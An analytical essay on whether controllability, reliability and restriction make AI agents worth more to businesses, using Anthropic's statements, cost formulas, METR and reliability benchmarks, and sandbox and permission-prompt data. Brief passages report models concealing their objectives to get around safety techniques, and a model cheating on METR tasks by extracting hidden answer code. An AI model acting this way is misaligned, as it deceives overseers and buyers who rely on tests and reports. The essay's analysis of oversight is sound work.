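# Do controllability and reliability make restricted AI more commercially valuable?

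## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Businesses that use artificial intelligence mostly buy it from a handful of companies that train large models and sell access to them. The models write software, answer customers and read contracts. Increasingly, they also work as *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools, with little human input. Sellers and buyers both limit these systems. A seller may stop a model from answering certain questions, and a buyer may keep it away from certain files or accounts. *Restricted AI* is an AI system that someone deliberately prevents from taking some actions, covering some topics, or serving some users or uses that it otherwise could.

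Some of the people who sell AI argue that making a system safe also makes it worth more, even though one would expect a tool that does less to sell for less. They say businesses pay for systems they can predict, limit and check. If they are right, a company racing its rivals does not have to choose between safety and revenue. The company best known for this argument is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), it is now a public company worth about $1 trillion.

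### What the proponents claim

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a conversation at Stanford's business school that "It's actually really good for business to be safe" (McDowell, 2026). She argued that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which are risk-averse, and that none of them asks for a model that invents more facts or gives more harmful answers. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that "Businesses value trust and reliability" and spoke of "synergies" between the company's safety research and its sales. Researchers who try to make a model stick to human instructions are working on something that paying customers also want.

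So far this shows only that safety doesn't hurt sales. The full claim is that safety increases them. In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* (January 2026), Amodei said that the guardrails Anthropic pioneered "drove demand" for its products. By her account, large firms told the company they were choosing Claude because of the guardrails, and competitors concluded that they had to offer similar ones to win those customers. She calls this a race to the top. If she is right, competition would spread safety without a law or an agreement between rivals. She added that training Claude on a framework of ethical principles had made it more capable. That would be a *negative alignment tax*, meaning a safety measure that makes the system perform or sell better.

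Some support comes from outside Anthropic. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software firm Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt the model was more secure. This is stronger evidence than claims from executives selling the product, but Salesforce is Anthropic's business partner and Johnston offers no figures.

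But Claude was also very capable. Kahn attributes its success with businesses largely to better performance on the tasks they care about, especially coding. When David Stiepleman, the host of the Sixth Street conversation, asked whether Anthropic was attracting cautious clients, Amodei began her answer by describing how powerful the models were. A customer who buys the best coding model and gets the guardrails with it has not shown that it would pay for the guardrails.

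### What the critics answer, and what Anthropic concedes

Critics reply that restrictions prevent some uses that customers want, and that those customers will go to a supplier that allows them. A company that restricts its AI when its competitors don't therefore loses sales, and perhaps its position as a leading developer, while the risky product reaches the market anyway.

Anthropic's leaders grant a fair amount of this. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Dario Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that the company's safety work made it "even harder for ourselves". This seems to conflict with the idea that safety is a selling point. Later that month, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its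 chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defending the change to TIME magazine on the grounds that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's pitch to investors may support the same conclusion. After reading the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to see at least some of its safety work as money lost.

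In her Stanford talk, Daniela Amodei made the most useful concession, because she identified where safety and sales conflict. She said the two were fully aligned "until pretty recently", but now "the tension is about time". Anthropic had held back its new Mythos class of models from general release for fear that people would use it for cyberattacks. Customers told the company that they also believed in cyber defence but wanted the model anyway. Amodei called the conversation uncomfortable.

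Amodei's two examples differ in who gets hurt. A model that invents facts hurts the firm that relies on it, while a model that helps break into computer networks may hurt anybody, and the firm that wants early access is often not the one at risk. Yet both are called safety, a word she considers overloaded. According to Kahn, business customers like Claude because they feel that users have a harder time pushing it into giving out bioweapon instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech, a list that also mixes the two kinds of harm. A leak of company secrets hurts the customer, who will pay to avoid it. A bioweapon is a *third-party harm*, meaning damage to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, and it is much less clear that any customer pays to avoid that.

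### Reliability, controllability, auditability, restriction

The word "safe" also blurs several properties of the system itself.

*Reliability* is how consistently a system does a task correctly, over repeated runs and varied conditions. *Controllability* is how far the people responsible for a system can direct, limit, correct and stop it. *Auditability* is how well an outsider can determine afterwards what a system did and why. *Restriction* is a limit on what a system is allowed to do, regardless of how well it does it.

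In general, an AI system can quite easily be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. Anthropic's executives told Kahn that Claude's reliability as a business tool was essentially inseparable from its emphasis on safety, which may be true for Claude.

A system can be reliable even if its user cannot correct it. For example, a firm might buy a sealed product that reads invoices and posts them to the accounts, and gets 9,999 in 10,000 right. The firm cannot change its settings, interrupt it or undo an entry. For a year nobody minds. Then the sales tax changes, and the product keeps applying the old rate to every invoice while the firm waits for the supplier to send an update.

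A system can be controllable and still make frequent mistakes. Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs put an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of the vending machines at Anthropic's headquarters. According to Kahn, the model failed to raise prices on goods in high demand, directed payments to an account that did not exist, gave all Anthropic staff a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers, and stocked up on tungsten cubes. Presumably the staff could have overruled it or switched it off at any time, which would have limited the losses but not made the model better at running a shop.

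A heavily restricted system can also be unpredictable. For example, a customer-service chatbot might be allowed to discuss only refunds, with no access to accounts and no power to send money. If two customers describe the same broken kettle in slightly different words, the chatbot might promise one a full refund and tell the other that the warranty has run out. The restrictions keep it on the subject of refunds but don't make its answers consistent.

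Auditability is another separate property. A complete log of an agent's actions helps an investigator reconstruct a mistake but doesn't make mistakes less likely. It also shows what the agent did more clearly than why. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result".

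### Who sets the limit

A *buyer-set limit* is a restriction that the buyer chooses to put on an AI system. For example, a bank has an agent match invoices to orders but bars it from making payments. The bank knows what it gives up by setting this limit and can lift it next quarter if the agent proves trustworthy.

A *supplier-imposed limit* is a restriction that the customer did not ask for and cannot remove, such as an AI company blocking its model from answering some virology questions. Anthropic imposes such limits during both training and use. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told Kahn that the company screens scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses out of Claude's initial training data and runs separate AI models, called *classifiers*, to screen users' prompts and monitor Claude's answers. These limits are meant to protect people other than the customer. Anthropic wrote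 in its prospectus, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

Whether the buyer or the supplier sets a limit affects what counts as evidence. A sensible buyer sets a limit only when it expects to benefit, and drops the limit if that turns out to be wrong, so buyer-set limits look good in almost any data on what businesses do. In these cases the customer is paying for controllability, and the restriction is one use of it. Because the customer can also leave the limit off, having the choice will rarely make the product less valuable. A limit imposed by the supplier, however, may suit the customer, make no difference to it, or rule out what it wanted to buy.

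The US government was a customer of the last sort. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As Nolan recounts, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk. Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but the case is a poor measure of how much buyers in general dislike restrictions. Few customers can punish a supplier in this way, and a federal district court found the government's actions retaliatory, although a divided appeals panel later upheld the designation.

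The party that sets a limit on an AI model may not be the one it protects. For example, a retailer that puts a chatbot on its website benefits when the supplier has already made the model hard to provoke into hate speech, because screenshots of any such output would show the retailer's name.

### What a restriction is worth to the buyer

A simple formula keeps these effects apart. Write the net value of an AI system to its buyer as

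N = W − K − fL

W is the value of the work the system is allowed to do. K is the cost of supervision, which covers the staff who check the system's output, approve its actions and clean up the mistakes they catch. f is the rate of failures that nobody catches in time, and L is the cost of each such failure to the buyer. W, K and f are measured per month, and N is the most the buyer could pay for a month's use without losing money. Raising K usually lowers f, because more checking catches more mistakes.

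A restriction lowers W, or at best leaves it alone, since the system now does fewer things. In return it may lower K, because there is less to watch. It may lower f, if it removes the tasks that the system does badly. Or it may lower L, if it removes the actions whose failures are expensive. With the subscript 0 for the system before the restriction and 1 for the system after it, the buyer gains when

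(K₀ − K₁) + (f₀L₀ − f₁L₁) > W₀ − W₁

The claim that restriction adds value is true for buyers whose savings on supervision and failures exceed the value of the work they give up, and false for other buyers.

Restricting an agent can raise or lower its commercial value, as some invented figures for the bank show. Suppose an agent that is free to make payments does work worth $100,000 a month. If the bank bars it from making payments, a clerk has to release each one, and the value of the agent's work drops to $80,000. An uncaught mistake costs $20,000 if money has left the bank, and $2,000 if it is only a wrong entry in a ledger.

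| Agent | May it pay? | W | K | f (per month) | L | N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-prone | Yes | $100,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Error-prone | No | $80,000 | $15,000 | 2 | $2,000 | $61,000 |
| Dependable | Yes | $100,000 | $5,000 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $93,000 |
| Dependable | No | $80,000 | $4,000 | 0.1 | $2,000 | $75,800 |

The bar on payments doubles the error-prone agent's net value. The agent makes as many uncaught mistakes as before, but they cost the bank less, and the bank needs fewer people to watch it. With the dependable agent, the same bar costs the bank $17,200 a month. Reliability and restriction are to some extent substitutes, although they are often praised together. A limit that adds value with this year's model may therefore reduce the value of next year's if that model is more reliable.

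The product fL is an average, so it is the same for one loss of $1 million as for a thousand losses of $1,000, but few managers see these as equal. Amodei has remarked that businesses are risk-averse. When a loss is rare and ruinous, such a buyer will act as though L were larger than its accountants say, and will accept tighter limits as a result.

By the same calculation, a vaccine maker loses some of W to the virology block. The block does not make the model's mistakes on the remaining work rarer or less costly, so K, f and L stay the same and N falls by the full value of the lost work. A chain of shoe shops never asks about viruses, so its N does not change. An AI company could therefore add the block, sell to many shoe shops and report record revenue, even though the block did not raise what any customer would pay. A high N does not guarantee a sale either, because buyers subtract the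 price and compare what is left with what rival suppliers offer.

N does not include the harm to third parties that the virology block is meant to prevent. If a stranger uses a model to make a pathogen, the shoe shops' calculations stay the same unless a court, regulator or insurer makes them pay part of the cost. Anthropic has a broader duty. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This duty does not bind Anthropic's customers.

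## Reliability and the cost of checking the work

A more reliable system lowers both costs in the formula for N, supervision and uncaught failures. The value of this to a buyer depends on how errors build up over a long job and how much it costs to look for them.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps in a row, and one wrong step ruins the job. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it finishes the job correctly with probability p²⁰. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on AI testing, gives the example of an agent that is right 95% of the time per step, which finishes only 36% of its 20-step jobs correctly. At 99% per step, the agent finishes 82% correctly, and at 99.9%, it finishes 98%. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore cuts failures from nearly one job in five to one in fifty.

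This calculation assumes that mistakes go unrepaired, but agents often fix their own. A coding agent, for example, can run its tests, see that something broke and fix it. If an agent fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do damage, its error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes therefore does as well over 20 steps as one that gets 99.9% right and fixes none.

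Agents already recover well from some tool failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately made agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and most models stayed almost as accurate as before. But a tool that times out usually returns an error message. An agent that has misread a contract gets no such signal, so agents would probably catch fewer of their own mistakes than this result suggests.

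Errors also tend to recur on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every run had been a coin flip, the agent would have passed all six on only about one task in 64.

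Failures within a job probably cluster in the same way, because an agent that misunderstands the request at the start will get many of the later steps wrong. If all 20 steps always succeeded or failed together, a 99% success rate per step would mean a 99% success rate per job. The 82% figure assumes that steps fail independently, so it shows how errors can compound but probably underestimates the actual success rate.

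### When checking pays

Suppose a job is worth $50 to the buyer. A full check costs $15 and finds and fixes every error. An uncaught error costs $400. Let e be the share of jobs that contain an error. A checked job is worth $50 − $15 = $35 whatever e is, and an unchecked job is worth $50 − $400e on average. The two are equal when e = 15/400, so checking pays when the error rate is above 3.75%.

At an error rate of 10%, a job is worth $10 to the buyer unchecked and $35 checked, so the buyer checks it. At 1%, an unchecked job is worth $46, so the buyer skips the check.

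Between these two points, the savings from better reliability are uneven. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 4% saves this buyer nothing, because it still has to check every job, while cutting it from 4% to 1% saves $11 a job. In practice the savings are smoother, because a draft with fewer errors is quicker to check and correct. But much of the saving still comes from being able to stop checking, so a supplier could more than halve its error rate without its customers noticing much difference in their costs.

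The buyer also has to know that the error rate is low enough. If it checks 79 typical jobs and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.75%. The check costs $1,185, and the buyer may have to repeat it for a new version of the model.

Checks also miss some errors. If a check finds only half of them, it saves money only when the error rate is above 7.5%. A buyer with a careless reviewer should therefore check less often than a buyer with a good reviewer, or find a better reviewer.

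Checking only some of the jobs is often best. Suppose the error rate is 5%, and the agent flags a fifth of its jobs as doubtful, which contain nine-tenths of the errors. Averaged over all jobs, checking only the flagged ones costs $3 per job and the missed errors cost another $2. The average job is then worth $45, compared with $35 if every job is checked and $30 if none are. An agent that can flag its likely errors can therefore be worth much more than one that has the same error rate but can't.

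### How reliable agents are in 2026

Tests of AI agents usually report the average success rate, which doesn't show how much results vary between attempts. In 2024, τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds, used a stricter measure called pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts.

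For example, take two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the others, so its pass^5 is 60%. The other has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so its pass@5 is 99% but its pass^5 is only 8%. A buyer can give the first agent the tasks it is good at, but has to check everything the second one does.

Rabanser and colleagues built on this idea. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA, which are more open-ended and require browsing the web and handling files. The agents attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions in five ways, changed the format of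 the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

They then scored consistency, robustness and predictability separately from accuracy. For example, if an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five.

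Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even though accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Some models still did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request.

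Recent models, especially Claude models, are much better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but they are less good at identifying which of their answers are wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at picking out failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A buyer who used these ratings to decide which τ-bench jobs to check would usually do about as well by picking jobs at random. On GAIA, most models had some ability to pick out their failures, but that ability has not clearly improved.

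This test is small. It included only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors, and it used one agent set-up per benchmark. Stronger models have come out since.

METR's figures are more encouraging. METR gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to this task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the *80% time horizon* is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

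The forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. Metavert took the later figures from METR's data file.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |
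| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

Between GPT-5 and the early Mythos Preview, the 50% and 80% horizons both grew more than sevenfold in about eight months. By this measure, reliability has kept pace with capability, although METR added tasks between the two measurements. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this may be noise, but a buyer who compared only the 50% horizons could easily choose the wrong model.

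METR and Rabanser's group seem to disagree mostly because they measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues removed accuracy from their scores to see whether models had become steadier than their accuracy alone would suggest, while METR leaves it in. A buyer who gives an agent the same job every year cares about the raw error rate, which has fallen a lot. A 25-minute task was about the longest GPT-5 could complete four times in five, and newer models succeed at tasks of that length more often. But a buyer who hands over longer jobs as the models improve will see about as many failures as before.

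The buyer in the example could stop checking only at a success rate of 96.25%, well above 80%. If the curve for the early Mythos Preview has the usual logistic shape and passes through both points in the table, it reaches 96.25% at tasks of very roughly 18 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the usual curve fits worst at about these lengths.

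Measurements of long time horizons are also uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Metavert also cites a May 2026 METR report in which at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. This matters to buyers because the cheapest check is an automatic test, which an agent can pass by cheating instead of doing the work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly affect how fast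 they double.

Agents do worse on ordinary work than on benchmark tasks, which are self-contained and easy to grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal use of AI. The extrapolated length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

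METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly on some tasks but were weaker where the work called for judgment. In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

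Judgment is also expensive to check. Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but it takes an expert to judge whether a research plan is good, and that may take almost as long as writing one. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the newest Claude model's weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made them harder to describe. They are presumably harder to spot too, so the cost of finding each remaining error may rise as e falls.

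### Whether review is the bottleneck

Programmers have used AI heavily for longer than people in most other professions, and they routinely check each other's work. A programmer submits a proposed change, known as a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. If checking limits AI's value, software companies should be among the first affected.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers were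 not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same that month. They estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data cannot show how much of it came from AI. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

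Meanwhile, the total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The company responded by moving much of the checking to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

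After the target came in, pull requests written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable ones by the same author. Human review was not a hard limit, however, since output still doubled. The company made this possible by having people read less of the code.

The company acted as though many changes had an error rate below the break-even point for checking. So far this seems to have done no harm. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching little that software would miss. Or there may be damage that these measures don't detect, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The researchers think their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but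 cannot rule out slower damage.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

This could simply be because writing code is only part of the work behind a release, so it doesn't prove that review is the bottleneck. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the old time, and the team ships 30% more. The other 64% might include a lot of review, but also design, testing, meetings and waiting for decisions. Lack of review capacity also doesn't explain the downloads, which depend on whether people want the software.

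Review therefore looks like one bottleneck among several. The evidence from He and colleagues that it is a bottleneck is good, but it comes from one company, which eased the problem within a year. A supplier that makes checking cheaper is selling something valuable, but a buyer that cuts its checking costs to zero may still be delayed by its own planning meetings.

### From reliable to restricted

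The value of reliability is a reason to pay for restrictions only if restricting a system makes it more reliable and compares well with other ways of doing so.

Restriction can help. The agents in Rabanser and colleagues' tests became moderately more reliable on τ-bench, which gives an agent a small set of tools and a narrow range of valid actions, but not on GAIA. Rewording a request also did less harm on τ-bench for most of the leading models. On GAIA, an agent that reads a request slightly differently may run an entirely different web search, while a booking agent has few ways to go wrong. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the common-sense idea that a narrow job is easier to do consistently.

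Narrowing a job doesn't always work, however. If Fithian is right that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI, cutting a half-hour task into two-minute pieces will gain much less than cutting a five-hour task into half-hour pieces. The pieces also have to fit together, and someone has to check that they do.

The earlier example shows how restriction compares with the alternatives. Suppose the buyer has 80 routine jobs and 20 difficult ones, and the agent makes errors on 1% of the routine jobs and 30% of the difficult ones. As before, each job is worth $50, a check costs $15 and an uncaught error costs $400.

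| Policy | Total net value |
| --- | --- |
| Let the agent do everything, check nothing | $2,280 |
| Let the agent do everything, check everything | $3,500 |
| Restrict the agent to routine jobs, check nothing | $3,680 |
| Let the agent do everything, check only the difficult jobs | $4,380 |
| Use a better model with 1% errors on all jobs, check nothing | $4,600 |

Restricting the agent beats both simple policies because the buyer knows which jobs are difficult. But a buyer who knows that can do even better by letting the agent attempt those jobs and checking the results. Restriction is the best policy only if the difficult jobs are too expensive to check, or if the buyer can't trust itself to check them every time.

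The better model beats them all without any restriction if it costs less than $220 extra per 100 jobs. This is roughly what has happened on METR's tasks, where newer models handle work that older ones often got wrong, without anyone narrowing the work. A supplier's restriction can even keep a more reliable model from buyers. The early Mythos Preview has by far the longest 80% horizon in METR's data, and it belongs to the class of models that Anthropic held back from general release.

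Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway, so there is no point in studying reliability separately. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but answer that no current model is close to that on realistic work. This is a good reason to measure reliability but a weaker reason to restrict models, because a buyer only needs an error rate below its own break-even point. For short, routine jobs, a better model may reach that point first.

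A better model doesn't limit the damage from the errors it still makes. In the τ-bench tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, including the newest. An agent that gets one refund in a thousand wrong might overpay that customer by $50, or by $50,000 if nothing prevents a payment that large.

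## Limits on what an AI agent can touch

A retailer could prevent that $50,000 overpayment by capping each refund at $100. With so little at stake each time, the retailer might let the agent issue refunds without a person's approval. Limiting what an agent can do may therefore lead a buyer to give the agent more work.

Other limits also lower L, the buyer's loss from an uncaught failure. A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which an agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. Narrow credentials give an agent access to one database but not to the rest. An undo function lets staff restore whatever the agent changed. Each of these covers only some failures. An undo function can bring back a deleted file, but it can't recall a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

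### From approvals to sandboxes

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on a programmer's own computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

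Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox the company added. Inside it, Claude can edit files in the project folder and connect to approved servers without asking, but it can't change other files or connect to other servers unless it gets permission. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

People are bad at reviewing an AI agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, and programmers may be more careful when they are. But Claude Code users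 approve 97% of permission requests, while they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests they read the plans more closely.

In the same experiment, *auto mode*, a classifier that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It makes supervision better and less work for the user, but it doesn't limit the agent's access in advance as a sandbox does.

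To compare the two using invented costs, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that would normally need approval, and two of them are dangerous. Reading each request takes a programmer 30 seconds, which costs 75 cents. A dangerous action costs the firm $10,000 if the agent has wide access and $500 if it works in a sandbox. The catch rates come from the experiment, and auto mode's running cost is negligible.

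| Access | Who checks | Cost of checking | Expected damage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide | Nobody | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Wide | Programmer | $750 | $17,280 | $18,030 |
| Wide | Auto mode | $0 | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Sandbox | Programmer | $750 | $864 | $1,614 |
| Sandbox | Nobody | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Sandbox | Auto mode | $0 | $110 | $110 |

When the agent has wide access, the programmer should read its requests, because reading each one costs 75 cents and saves $2.72 on average. In the sandbox, reading a request saves only 14 cents, so the programmer should stop reading them. Almost all of the sandbox's benefit comes from reducing damage, and very little from saving the programmer's time.

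The sandbox is worth about $17,000 to a firm that relies on its programmers to check the agent, but only about $2,100 to a firm that already has auto mode. Better checking makes restriction less valuable, just as better reliability does.

The firm also has to weigh the sandbox's drawbacks against its benefits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, first ran entirely inside a sealed virtual computer, and whenever that failed to start, the product was unusable. Corporate security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside it.

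An 84% drop in requests means that the agent interrupts people less, but doesn't show that they give it more work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but these users chose to adopt it and may have been keener anyway. Anthropic's own staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which the company would have refused to allow a year before it wrote about containment. But Anthropic attributes much of this change to better models and safeguards, which made failures less likely, so the sandbox can't be the only cause.

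Without a sandbox, many users would realistically run the agent with no supervision. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users could turn off the original approval system, and many did when it became tiresome.

### How firms limit their own agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of business practice, though it is a little old. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the agents whose builders answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

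Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each step.

The teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow. They also limited access. One team's agent investigates faults and writes bug reports but can't change the live system. Another team's agent gets the same permissions as the person using it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with strict automatic tests of the results. It is only one case, but it fits the idea that a firm can supervise an agent less closely once it has limited the damage the agent can do.

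Among people with deployed agents, 80% said they built them to raise productivity and only 12% to reduce risk. They accepted the limits because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and studied agents that had reached at least a pilot, so the survey can't show whether tightly limited agents succeed more often than loosely limited ones.

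It is also unclear how long firms will want such limits. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the limits to models that were not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If so, the limits should loosen as models improve. But Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

The limits have already loosened, at least in coding. The most advanced models the interviewed teams mentioned were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, all from 2025. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight and reviewing their finished code in the morning. People still check the work, but at the end instead of every ten steps.

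### Salesforce's script

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets businesses build agents for jobs such as customer service. In late 2025 the company began to rely less on language models and more on fixed rules. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was retreating from language models and said it was using them more deliberately.

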